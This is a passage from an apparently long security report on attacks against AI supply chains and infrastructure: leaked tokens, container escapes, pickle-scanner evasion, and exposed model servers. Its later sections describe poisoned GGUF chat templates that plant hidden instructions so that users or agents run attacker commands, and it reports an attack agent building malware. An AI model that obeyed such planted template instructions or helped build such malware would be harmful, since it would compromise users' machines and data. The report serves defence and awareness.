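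In July 2026, OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory during a security test that ended in the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported them to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, which released fixes on 27 July. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) explains that the flaws could give someone unintended access to the internet. Willison counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff in JFrog's release notes. JFrog warned in its notice that an attacker could combine several flaws into a critical attack if the server's owner had allowed access without logging in, which Artifactory forbids by default.

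JFrog listed 13 flaws that day. Some let a user make the server contact addresses it shouldn't, others let an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers, and one could let a user with few rights run code. On 12 August it published two that concern the cache directly. One could let someone without an account get untrusted package content stored, and the other could let a user with few rights tamper with the stored descriptions of packages. JFrog names no discoverer for either. A critical flaw followed on 28 August. It could let an outsider with network access become an administrator, even under the default settings.

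JFrog published 43 Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with eight in the whole of 2024, probably because people and AI models were looking much harder. Cache poisoning was already a known problem. GitHub Security Lab (2024) had reported an earlier flaw of this type, which JFrog fixed within a week.

JFrog argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security, and says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs matter, but they can't prevent attacks that happen before the maker knows of the flaw. They also depend on customers, because JFrog updates its cloud service itself but companies that run their own copy of the software have to install each release. The July release included a new version of Java and changes that could interrupt some downloads, so administrators had good reason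 to test it first.

Despite these flaws, Larkfield would be better off using a mirror than having every employee download directly from PyPI, as long as it treats the mirror as one of its most sensitive machines. It also needs a way to check packages without relying on information from the mirror.

### What the registries' defences would have stopped

Both of the later PyPI cases involved a long-lived token. PyPI offers an alternative called Trusted Publishing, in which a maintainer registers the build process that may publish the project. When that process runs, the build service confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues a token that soon expires. There is then no permanent token to steal, and a thief who copies the temporary one has to use it almost immediately.

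Trusted Publishing works only if the project also removes its old tokens. Ultralytics had adopted it, but a token that was probably left over from before let the attacker attack a second time. It also doesn't help if the attacker controls the build. LiteLLM's scanner shared an environment with the publishing step, so malicious code there might have been able to request its own short-lived token. Separating the two steps closes that gap. PyPI also recommends requiring a person to approve each release, which would let a maintainer stop an unplanned one.

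Trusted Publishing can also produce a build attestation, a signed record of which source code and build process a package came from. Signing model files applies a similar idea to weights. In the Ultralytics case, attestations for the first two bad releases showed investigators that they had come through the project's normal build, so they knew to look there. The later two had no attestations, which pointed to a stolen token. Attestations did not protect users at the time because their installers did not check for them. An installer that expected an attestation could have refused the later releases, but it would have accepted the first two, whose attestations were accurate.

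Users can protect themselves by pinning, which means specifying the exact version of each package. These versions are listed in a lock file, which should also include a checksum for each package, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the package file, its checksum no longer matches and the installer rejects it. Pip's `freeze` command, which many developers use for pinning, records versions without checksums. Checksums would catch the altered package on Larkfield's mirror only if the lock file was made before the attacker poisoned the mirror. A lock file made afterwards from the mirror's copy would contain the altered package's checksum, so the installer would accept it.

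Pinning keeps out new code until somebody updates the list, but it doesn't help them decide whether the update is safe. A waiting period can help at that point by making the installer ignore any release younger than, for example, three days, in the hope that someone will find any malware first. When PyPI recommended waiting periods in April 2026, the uv installer already had the option and pip was about to add a convenient version.

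The table gives a judgement of what each measure would have done in the four cases, if everyone concerned had used it.

| Measure | PyTorch nightly | Ultralytics | Shai-Hulud | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Publishing, with old tokens removed | No effect, as the attacker owned the package on PyPI | Stops the last two releases | Stops most of the spread | Probably stops it, if publishing is separate from scanning |
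| Installer that requires the expected attestation | Stops it | Stops the last two releases | Stops most infected releases | Stops it, if LiteLLM had already been issuing attestations |
| Lock file with checksums | Little help, as users want each day's build | Protects until the next update | Protects until the next update | Protects until the next update |
| Three-day wait | Protects only until 28 December | Stops it | Stops most infected releases | Stops it |

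Registries also try to shorten attacks. PyPI's staff can quarantine a project, which makes it harder to install while somebody investigates (PyPI, 2024). Reports from trusted researchers can trigger a quarantine automatically. They did so for telnyx, but the quarantine still came nearly two hours after the first report, later than the one for LiteLLM. At 1,700 installations a minute, even a quick human response leaves many people exposed.

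### Waiting periods and security fixes

The delay that keeps out malware also postpones security fixes. When a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the new version with the old one and work out what was wrong. If a company waits three days to install the fix, attackers have that time to exploit the flaw, which may be long enough to break into a server that anyone on the internet can reach.

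PyPI suggests combining the wait with a scanner that looks for known flaws in the packages a company uses. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. This exception is fairly safe if it depends on an independent advisory about the flaw, but it would be much less safe if a maintainer could trigger it by calling a release urgent, since someone with a stolen token could do that too.

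With such an exception, the argument for waiting is strong. People caught the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx within four hours, and most ordinary updates contain nothing that a company needs the same week. But three days may be too short. The false torchtriton was on PyPI for about five days over Christmas before PyTorch learned of it, so a week would have been safer. No reasonable wait would stop an attacker who hides the malicious code well enough, or who registers an invented package name and leaves the package harmless for a month.

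Waiting also has a disadvantage if nearly everyone does it, because fewer people would run new releases early and some malware might go unnoticed until the wait was over. Users found the miner in Ultralytics because it slowed their computers, and FutureSearch found the malware in LiteLLM because it crashed one. Researchers who scan packages as soon as they appear can catch some malware that users would otherwise have found, but a registry that encourages its users to wait will need to pay for more of that scanning.

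## From late 2023: leaked tokens, shared hardware and exposed AI servers

An attacker with a working access token doesn't need anyone to load a malicious model or install a malicious package, and can often get the token without breaking in anywhere. Developers paste tokens into their code while testing it, and some later publish the code with the tokens still in it.

In November 2023, Bar Lanyado and his colleagues at Lasso searched for Hugging Face tokens that people had published this way. As Lanyado (2023) explains in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, the tokens follow a fixed pattern, so the team could search for them in public code on GitHub and in Hugging Face's own repositories. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so they split the search into many narrower ones. They then submitted each token to a Hugging Face service that returns its owner, the owner's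 organisations and the token's permissions.

The team found 1,681 tokens that still worked and gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these, 655 could write as well as read, and 77 could write to an organisation's repositories. Those 77 were the most dangerous. Some gave full control of the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, which are open-weight models with millions of downloads. To confirm the access, the team created a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account. A criminal could have replaced the models there, and even people who downloaded only from Meta as a precaution would have received the replacement.

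The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads, and read access to more than 10,000 private models. Hugging Face had withdrawn an older type of token that belonged to an organisation instead of a person, but Lasso found that the server still accepted these tokens for reading. The team made a small change to Hugging Face's Python library and used one of them to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed the fault after Lasso reported it, and many of the organisations revoked their leaked tokens the same day.

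Lasso's count shows what a small team could find in a month with ordinary search functions, and criminals could have run the same searches. It does not give a leak rate, because nobody knows how many tokens existed at the time. Lanyado criticised Hugging Face for not looking for exposed tokens itself, and recommended that it scan for and revoke them, as GitHub already did with its own tokens.

### The Spaces secrets and later leaks

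Tokens can also leak from the storage meant to protect them. The owner of a Space can store secrets with it, such as the key to a database or a paid model, so that the application can use them without revealing them to visitors. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure* of 31 May 2024, Hugging Face said it had detected unauthorised access to the Spaces platform that week and suspected that someone had read some of these secrets. The disclosure does not state how many users this affected or how the intruder got in.

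Hugging Face revoked some of its own tokens that were among the secrets. It could not revoke keys to other companies' services, so it advised users to replace every key or token they had stored. It also removed organisation tokens. When a whole team shares a token, nobody can tell from the logs which member used it, or whether a thief did. The company began protecting the secrets with a key management service, which keeps encryption keys separate from the data they unlock, and expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens. Lanyado had asked for such a system six months earlier.

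One platform's detection covers only its own tokens, but a company that builds AI products uses tokens from many platforms. In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz published a study of the private companies on Forbes magazine's AI 50 list, excluding the few with no presence on GitHub. The *Exposure Report* found that 65% of the companies studied had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify.

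Wiz searched places that ordinary scanners tend to miss: the records of past changes to files, the logs of automated builds, deleted copies of repositories, and the personal repositories of employees and contributors. A developer who deletes a token from a file usually leaves it in the record of past changes, where anyone can still read it. A large public presence on GitHub doesn't make leaks inevitable. One company with 60 public repositories and 28 members had none, while another with no public repositories and only 14 members had one. In the most serious case that Wiz describes, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models.

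Lasso counted tokens for a single platform, while Wiz counted companies with at least one leaked secret of any kind and searched more thoroughly, so the two studies don't show that leaks have become more common. Wiz also sells products that look for leaked secrets. A leaked token keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it, so Wiz's most worrying finding is probably that almost half of its attempts to warn companies failed to reach them or got no reply. Stolen credentials also played a part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

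### Tenant isolation when customers bring their own code

On a platform that runs models, an attacker may be able to reach other customers' data without stealing a token. Customers upload models, and the platform runs them and returns their answers. This often means running customers' own programs, since a pickle file can contain code and some platforms accept a whole container.

A platform therefore tries to let the program use a processor and answer requests, but do nothing else. The container hides the other programs and files on the machine. Network rules limit which of the platform's internal services the program can contact, and those services should require credentials. When Wiz tested three platforms in early 2024, its researchers could easily run their own code, since the platforms existed to run customers' code. They then looked for a way from that code into systems that held other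 customers' data, and found one on each platform.

Wiz uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, an old and harmless language model, to Hugging Face as a private pickle model. When the researchers asked it a question through the website, Hugging Face's machines loaded the file and ran the code inside. The platform would run a pickle model even if its own scanner had flagged the file as dangerous. The warning might stop a careful person from downloading the model, but it didn't protect Hugging Face's own machines.

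The model ran in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud, where an Amazon service provides each machine with its identity and credentials. Containers on the machine should not be able to use this service, but here they could, which Wiz describes as a common misconfiguration. The researchers' code used the service to obtain the machine's rights in the cluster, then used those rights to read secrets stored there. Wiz concluded that an attacker could then have reached other customers' private models.

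Spaces had a different weakness, in the step that builds each application from the customer's instructions before running it. Hugging Face isolated finished applications well, but builds had more access. They stored their results in an internal registry shared by many customers, where any build could read or overwrite anyone's files. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy.

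Wiz recommended blocking containers from reaching the machine's identity service and requiring a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face wrote that it had resolved all the issues and had separated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems. It also started using Wiz's products to monitor its cloud. It decided not to ban pickle for the time being because many of its users still relied on the format.

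### Replicate and SAP AI Core

Replicate, which lets developers run AI models, accepts complete containers from its customers. It placed a trusted program next to each container to pass requests in and answers out. The program and the container could not access each other's files, but they shared a network connection. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how researchers, working from inside their own container, read the trusted program's unencrypted traffic and inserted commands into it. The traffic went to a central queue that held requests from many customers.

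The researchers didn't need a password for the queue because the trusted program had already logged in. They redirected a request to their own server, read the question and the model's answer, and showed that they could change the answer. A criminal could have done this to other customers, who would have had little reason to suspect that the answer had not come from the model. For Larkfield, an altered summary of an insurance claim could be worse than a stolen one, since an employee might rely on it to approve or reject the claim.

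Three Replicate employees, who post as nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), explain in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* why the company had left the traffic unencrypted. They knew it needed encryption but thought isolating the containers gave them more time, and they had missed the shared connection. The two weaknesses were dangerous only in combination, and anyone who looked at one could have assumed the other protection was in place. On 2 February, less than 24 hours after Wiz suggested it, Replicate removed the containers' special network privileges. It has encrypted the traffic since 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

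SAP AI Core, the German software company's service for training and running models, had stricter network rules. A filter beside each customer's container blocked nearly all traffic to SAP's internal systems. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers bypassed the filter. SAP prevented customers from running code as an administrator but let them choose almost any other user identity, including the filter's own. The filter did not restrict traffic sent under its own identity, so the researchers' code could use that identity to contact anything on the internal network.

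Several services there required no login. A log server revealed its cloud credentials. Six file stores held code and training data, sorted into folders by customer number. Another service, which installed software on the cluster, let the researchers give themselves full administrator rights. An attacker with those rights could have read and altered other customers' models.

The customers had also given SAP AI Core credentials for their accounts with Amazon, Microsoft and other providers, so it could fetch their data. The researchers showed that an administrator could read such credentials in plain text. The researchers could also alter the container images and packages that SAP used internally, including those on its Artifactory server. An attack could therefore have spread from the AI service to other systems belonging to the customers and SAP.

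Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first of them on 16 February. Twelve days later Wiz got around that fix using two new flaws, and SAP finished its repairs on 15 May. Replicate could stop the attack by removing two network privileges from its customers' containers, whereas SAP had several internal services that accepted requests from their own network without a login. Wiz argues that requiring a login would have made getting past the filter a minor incident. That seems right, and it is a reason to judge a platform by what an attacker could do after the outer barrier fails.

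None of these three cases is evidence of a criminal attack. Wiz says no customer data was compromised at Replicate or SAP. But Wiz chose only a few platforms and got into other customers' environments on all of them, so other platforms probably had such flaws too.

### The Nvidia flaw that many clouds shared

In 2025 Wiz found a flaw in a component from Nvidia. Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP had each made their own mistakes, but a cloud provider could have this flaw just by using Nvidia's component.

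Nvidia's Container Toolkit lets containers use the graphics processor of the machine they run on, which they normally can't do. Each time one of these containers starts, the toolkit runs a setup program on the host machine, outside the container and with full privileges. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this program accepted some settings from the container. A malicious container, built with just three lines of instructions, could use those settings to make the program load the attacker's code and give the attacker control of the whole machine.

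The attacker could then read or change the data and models of every customer sharing the machine. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Nearly every AI cloud uses Nvidia's processors, and Wiz describes the toolkit as the backbone of many services at all the major cloud providers. An attacker who learned to exploit the flaw at one provider could therefore have tried the same container at others. Keeping the affected machines off the internet would not have helped, because the attack arrives inside a container that the provider has agreed to run.

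Wiz submitted the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin on 15 July. The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. Nvidia corrected it in 1.17.8, but each provider then had to install the new version, and customers cannot easily check whether their provider has done so.

An earlier flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, also let attackers escape the container. The toolkit checked that the folders it was about to connect were inside the container, but an attacker could change where a folder pointed after the check. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a conference talk, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) of Wiz describe using the flaw against two providers. At DigitalOcean they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models. At Replicate they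 found the password to the central queue and reached the queue for a second time. Encrypting the traffic does not protect a password that an intruder can read from the machine's files. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

After both flaws, Wiz advised against relying on containers as the only barrier between customers. A virtual machine gives each customer a separate operating system, so a program that escapes its container still has to break through another layer to reach anyone else. This usually makes it harder to share one processor among many small customers, which raises the provider's costs. The extra cost seems justified for a platform that runs code from anybody with an account. Before Larkfield puts any insurance claims on its provider's platform, it could reasonably ask whether its containers share an operating system with other customers' containers.

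### Ray clusters and the theft of computing power

The attacks on Ray required far less skill. Ray is an open-source program, maintained by Anyscale, that spreads the work of training or running a model over a cluster of machines. For years Ray had no login, as SecurityWeek notes in *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign*, so anyone who could reach the interface for submitting jobs over the network could run programs on the cluster.

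According to MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, attackers began using this in September 2023 and hit organisations in sectors including education, cryptocurrency and drug development. The security firm Oligo Security uncovered the campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. The firm's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* describes it as the first known case of attackers exploiting AI systems through flaws in the software that runs them.

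The intruders wanted computing power, but a Ray cluster also holds much of what its owners use in their daily work. Oligo found that many of the machines kept a history of typed commands, some of which could contain passwords for production systems. VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads* refers to thousands of affected companies, but Oligo's own post describes hundreds of companies with exposed clusters. Oligo's figure is safer to use because it is first-hand.

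Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes a second campaign, which the company detected in early November 2025. The attackers, calling themselves IronErn440, stored their malware in repositories on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab and GitHub removed some of the material, but the operation continued. Once inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray's normal job system to spread to its other machines. According to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), they mined cryptocurrency, stole data and used the machines to flood other websites with traffic. They also kept processor use below 60% to make the owners less likely to notice. This would avoid triggering an alarm that responds only to a fully loaded processor, the symptom that revealed the miner in Ultralytics.

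Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many of them the attackers took over. FastNetMon gives the same number for clusters, which would mean far more servers, since one cluster can contain many. Even so, exposure seems to have grown a great deal after the first campaign made the danger public.

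### Whether Ray's missing login was a flaw

Researchers from the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI, among others, reported five weaknesses in Ray in 2023. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which the ShadowRay attackers used. The public record of the flaw, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, includes Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant" because the documentation says Ray is only for strictly controlled networks.

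Anyscale had a reasonable argument. Ray's function is to run whatever code its users send. A login would not make a cluster safe to share with strangers, because anyone who logged in could still do everything the earlier attackers did. It might even encourage some administrators to put clusters on the open internet, believing the login protected them. Anyscale designed Ray to rely on the surrounding network to control access, and an organisation that follows its instructions is not exposed to this attack.

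The researchers were more concerned with what organisations did in practice. Cloud networks are complicated, and one wrong setting can open a port that its owner believes is closed. Unless the cluster requires a login, that mistake gives an attacker control of all of it. SAP's internal services had the same weakness because they were safe only while nobody got past the filter.

The disagreement also made things worse for users. VentureBeat explains that a disputed flaw has no patch and may not show up in security scans. A company could therefore scan its systems and get a clean result for a cluster that anyone could control. Many security teams already have more warnings than they can handle, and it is hard to blame them for missing a problem that their tools did not list.

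Anyscale responded to the first campaign by publishing a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster. Ray later added a token-based login in version 2.52, and OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2*, a public record of the flaw, now links to the instructions for it. Administrators have to switch the login on, so it will mostly protect people who already know about the danger, as with PyTorch's restricted loader.

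On balance, the researchers had the better case. Anyscale was right that a private network matters more than a login, but an organisation can have both, and a token takes very little effort to set up. A rule that exists only in the documentation doesn't protect someone who hasn't read it or has misunderstood their own network.

### Stolen access to paid models

Attackers can steal the credentials of somebody who pays for a powerful model and use it without taking over the machines it runs on. The security firm Sysdig named this LLMjacking in May 2024, after watching an attack. The attackers broke into a system through an outdated web component, took the cloud credentials stored there and checked which of ten AI services they could use. They appeared to be planning to sell the access to others, who would send their questions through an intermediary server and never see the stolen credentials.

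Sysdig also estimated what the theft could cost the victim if the thief used Claude 2, an Anthropic model that Amazon offered at the time. Amazon charged an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens (here, the short pieces of text in which providers measure use, not access tokens). An account could process up to 500,000 of them a minute in each region of Amazon's cloud. At that rate, a thief would add $8 a minute to the victim's bill in one region, or $32 a minute across four regions, which is $46,080 a day.

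Suppose somebody steals such credentials from Larkfield at six on a Friday evening, and the finance department notices at nine on Monday morning. In those 63 hours the thief could run up a bill of $120,960. An alert that led someone to cut off access within an hour would limit the loss to $1,920. These are upper limits for one old model, since few thieves would have enough buyers to use the full quota day and night. Prices and quotas have also changed since. But the possible loss still grows with the time it takes to notice the theft and with the size of the quota, so a company should not leave its quota far above what it needs.

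In January 2025 Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit against a group that had used its customers' keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft, the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources, sold access to the models and helped buyers get around the models' safety restrictions to produce harmful images. If a developer leaves a key in public code, the victim can be billed for the buyers' use, and the provider's records will show the victim's account as the source of whatever they generate.

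### Model servers open to the internet

Some organisations leave a model where anyone can use it without credentials. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, does not require a password. This is fairly harmless by default, because Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine. But people often change that setting so that a colleague or another program can use the model, and if no firewall blocks outside requests, anyone on the internet can then use it too.

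Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In September 2025 Cisco's security researchers reported finding just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. About a fifth were offering a model at the time. In January 2026 the security firm SentinelOne and Censys, a company that continually scans internet addresses, reported about 175,000 exposed servers in 130 countries.

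The second figure is so much larger mainly because the researchers looked for longer and had broader data. They combined 293 days of scans, containing more than seven million observations, and counted every host that appeared at any point. Many were visible only briefly, and a home computer whose address changed could be counted more than once. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many servers an attacker could use on a given day, but better evidence of how many people make the mistake at some time in a year.

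Criminals look for these servers. Pillar Security set up decoys that resembled exposed AI systems and recorded about 35,000 attack sessions over several weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. It linked part of the activity to a service that resold access to other people's models. One attacker can start thousands of sessions automatically, so the count is a better guide to how quickly an exposed server will attract attention than to the number of criminals or victims.

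Someone who runs a small model on a desktop computer may lose little more than electricity and some speed. The danger is greater when the model can use tools, meaning that it can call other software to search files or contact a service, if its owner has connected any. Nearly half of the hosts in the SentinelOne and Censys study reported that their models could do this. If Larkfield's engineer gave the claims model a tool for looking up policyholders and then left the server open, a stranger could try asking the model for policyholders' records. Egress control might not stop this, because the records would leave in the model's ordinary replies.

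## From 2024: malicious repositories that pass a hub's checks

In early 2024, researchers at JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that took hidden actions when users loaded them. Hugging Face's checks had caught none, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article. Most of the models seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, but JFrog considered ten malicious.

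Hugging Face has since added outside scanners to its own Picklescan, and it shows their results on each file's page. An attacker can therefore upload a file, see which scanners flag it, change the file and try again. Picklescan is open source, so an attacker can also run it on their own computer.

### Files that the scanner and the loader read differently

A scanner has to predict what a loading program will do with a file, and it can get this wrong if the two programs read the file differently. For example, the scanner may stop at an error that the loader ignores.

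In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two models that exploited this weakness, and named the technique nullifAI. PyTorch normally packs its pickle files in a ZIP archive. These models used 7z, a different compression format, and Picklescan apparently did not recognise the contents as a pickle. Two other scanners, from Protect AI and ClamAV, reported no problem, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

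The pickles inside were also damaged. Python ran the malicious function near the start, then reached the damaged part and stopped with an error. Picklescan stopped at the same place but did not list the dangerous functions before the damage. A user would probably have concluded that the file was corrupt, but by then the function had opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's computer.

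Screenshots of the repositories suggest that nobody noticed the models for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). They probably did little harm. PyTorch's usual loading function cannot open a 7z archive, so a victim would have had to unpack it first, and Karlo Zanki, who found the models, thought they looked like a test of a new method. Hugging Face removed them and updated Picklescan to handle broken pickles.

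Researchers soon found more disagreements of this kind. In March 2025 the software security firm Sonatype published four flaws in Picklescan, two of which involved ZIP archives with small internal inconsistencies. Picklescan failed on these archives, but PyTorch loaded them normally. In December JFrog published three more flaws. In one, a wrong checksum stopped Picklescan from reading an archive, while PyTorch ignored the checksum. In another, a misleading file extension caused Picklescan to treat a pickle as something else. Picklescan's developers had fixed all three in September.

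Each repair removes one difference in how programs read a file, but others are likely as long as separate programs interpret the same complicated format. A hub could avoid much of the problem by refusing any model file that its scanner cannot read in full. Honest uploaders would lose very little, because a damaged archive is no use to them.

### Functions missing from the block list

Attackers can also exploit gaps in Picklescan's list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs cites work by the security firm Checkmarx, which found other functions that could run code but were not on the list. One of the four flaws Sonatype found was that the list omitted pip, the Python package installer. A pickle could therefore use pip to install a malicious package from elsewhere, and the scanner would detect only a call to a widely used tool. The remaining flaw JFrog found was in how Picklescan compared names.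 If a function belonged to a submodule of a forbidden module, Picklescan could give it a milder label than it would have given the module itself.

Scanners also usually check a file without comparing it to the description on its page. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a researcher describes a repository presented as Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. It had no weights, only a 10.2KB pickle that opened a reverse shell. Even a small language model normally takes up hundreds of megabytes, so the size alone should have raised suspicion. The repository was online for three days and had 108 downloads. When the researcher found it, every scanner on Hugging Face either had reported "No issue" or still had the file in its queue.

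Hugging Face often labels dangerous files as unsafe without blocking them, so a correct label may not protect anyone. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository whose pickles collected sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

One reason for this caution is that Picklescan raises many false alarms, so automatic blocking would remove a lot of legitimate work. That reason does not apply to files still waiting to be scanned. Hugging Face could hold back uploads from new accounts until every scanner had finished, which would delay them only briefly.

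### Payloads that arrive after the download

An attacker can also keep the malicious program off the hub. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. An impostor copied its description almost word for word into a repository under the account Open-OSS. The security firm HiddenLayer identified the repository as malicious on 7 May, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026).

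The page told users to run a script that would supposedly install what the model needed and start it. The script read an address from a public website for storing text, then downloaded further programs from that address. The attackers could therefore change what victims received without editing the repository, as The Hacker News points out in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). On Windows, the last of these programs took screenshots and stole browser data, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script, most of them named after well-known models.

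The protections against malicious pickles were irrelevant because the victim ran the script deliberately. A scanner that examined the script might have flagged its disguised address, but it could not have examined programs stored elsewhere.

The fake became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. HiddenLayer called the figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The inflated count was probably part of the attack, because it put the repository where real users would find it and gave them a reason to trust it. Nobody has published a reliable number of victims.

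Larkfield might well want a tool like Privacy Filter to remove names from insurance claims before its staff test a new model on them. If its engineer had run the script, changing the passwords would not have been enough, because the program also stole session cookies. These keep a browser logged in, and a thief can use them to get past a second login check. HiddenLayer advised victims to treat the whole computer as compromised and wipe it before logging in to anything from it.

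In late November 2026 attackers used Hugging Face only for advertising. JFrog found 3,501 Spaces that promoted cheats for computer games, according to TechRadar. The Spaces sent visitors to GitHub and then to an outside website with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The attackers created the pages in waves and apparently expected to lose each batch within a couple of days. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them. How well such a campaign works depends on how quickly the hub notices hundreds of similar pages, and a file scanner does very little to help with that.

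### Diffusers and the failed consent check

In 2026 researchers disclosed several flaws in Diffusers, including CVE-2026-44827, that bypassed the `trust_remote_code` check and let a repository's code run even if the user had left the setting off. A library like Diffusers assembles an image generator from several components, and a program can usually load them in more than one way. Every loading method that can run a Python file needs the same check, because an attacker can use any that lacks it.

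These flaws are more troubling than carelessly switching the setting on, because they affected people who had followed the advice and would have had no reason to read Python files they believed the library would ignore. Updating Diffusers fixes a known flaw, but it is safer to download only the files the model needs and to load them inside a container without valuable tokens.

### GGUF files with hidden programs and altered templates

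In November 2026 an account called Mir2k spread a malicious Windows program in GGUF files, which contain no pickle for a scanner to examine. Mir2k put the program after the last block of weights, where it did not affect the model's answers. Düzgün found it in the scan of 26 November.

According to ThreatRoundup, Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which are versions altered to refuse fewer requests. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates their upload to 22 and 24 November. Both carried the hidden program, but their chat templates were still clean.

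On 26 November Mir2k replaced the templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new template contained a secret instruction for the model to begin every answer with a particular command. If the user pasted that command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program, which its maker called ollie, could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

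The attack was hard to detect because neither half could do anything alone. The program was inert until something extracted it, and the template was only text. Mir2k had compressed one copy of the program so that it no longer looked like a program, and had put half a megabyte of filler after the other copy, which would defeat a scanner that read only the end of the file. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on either. Because of the delay, a hub that checked templates only when a repository first appeared would also have found nothing wrong.

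Another account, timdedid, targeted agents. It published three identical copies of a small model and advertised them to people who work in security. Whenever a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The Mir2k attack needed a person to paste a command, but an agent with command-line access might have followed this instruction without anyone noticing. Düzgün could not recover the final stage, so the attack's purpose is unknown.

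The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November, including 1,946 downloads of the two from Mir2k. An independent check the next day put the total at 2,807, according to Faisal. The number of infected computers is probably much smaller, because anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the program without the template that would activate it, and later users still had to paste the command. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library on 28 November.

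### Responsibility for chat templates

Hugging Face had known about this possibility for well over a year. Pillar Security had shown that a GGUF template could carry hidden instructions, and in June 2025 it had told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. According to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*, both companies replied that they did not class it as a direct vulnerability. They left it to users to vet their models.

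The companies' position is defensible as a matter of definition. Templates are meant to add text to a conversation, and many legitimate ones insert standing instructions. The software was working as designed, so the companies had no single error to fix. Hugging Face also removed the malicious models for breaching its content policy, which seems the right way to classify them.

It was much less satisfactory as a way of protecting users. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that most practitioners can see little of what their models receive. A hub can examine templates far more easily than its users can. Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 of them without running any. A person should look at any template that contains a PowerShell command. Hugging Face could also warn users when an uploader changes the template of a model they have already downloaded.

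A simple defence is for users to provide their own template when they start the model, which makes the software ignore the one in the file. Düzgün also published a tool, gguf-radar, that checks the template and any extra data, then rebuilds the file with the same weights. If Larkfield used a GGUF model for its claims, its engineer could run the file through gguf-radar before putting it on the company's server, then provide a template when starting the model.

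### The models that an AI agent built

On 24 November 2026, two days before Düzgün's scan, a new account published what looked like an adapted version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The files contained a program that steals credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an agent designed to attack computer systems, had built and tested the program while running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

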